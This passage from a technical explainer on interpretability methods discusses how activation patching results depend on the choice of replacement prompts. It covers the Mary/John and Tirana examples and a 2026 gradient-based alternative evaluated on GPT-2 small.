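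Removing parts in groups can reveal such backups, but $n$ parts form $2^n$ possible groups. Even after testing every group, a researcher who wants one score per part needs a rule for dividing the joint effects among the parts. Shapley's averaging is one such rule, but adopting it means choosing between axioms again.

The measured effect also depends on the replacement value, much as IG depends on its baseline. In the Mary and John task, Hanna and colleagues changed the second "John" to a third name. The model's preference for "Mary" over "John", measured on its raw outputs, fell from 3.80 to 0.03, so a patch in this task mostly measures the effect of losing a clue. In another task, they replaced "Tirana, the capital of" with a phrase about a different capital. The preference for the right country fell from 6.12 to −6.72 because the new phrase supported another answer, so a patch in this task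 measures the effect of replacing a clue with a contrary one.

*Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which different altered prompts for the same task led to different circuits. Its own method uses no altered prompts. It looks for patterns that a model's gradients share across paraphrases of the same prompt, and on GPT-2 small it ranked attention heads about as well as EAP-IG did. But the paper evaluated the rankings by patching the top-ranked heads with activations from altered prompts, so the evaluation still depends on which altered prompts are chosen.
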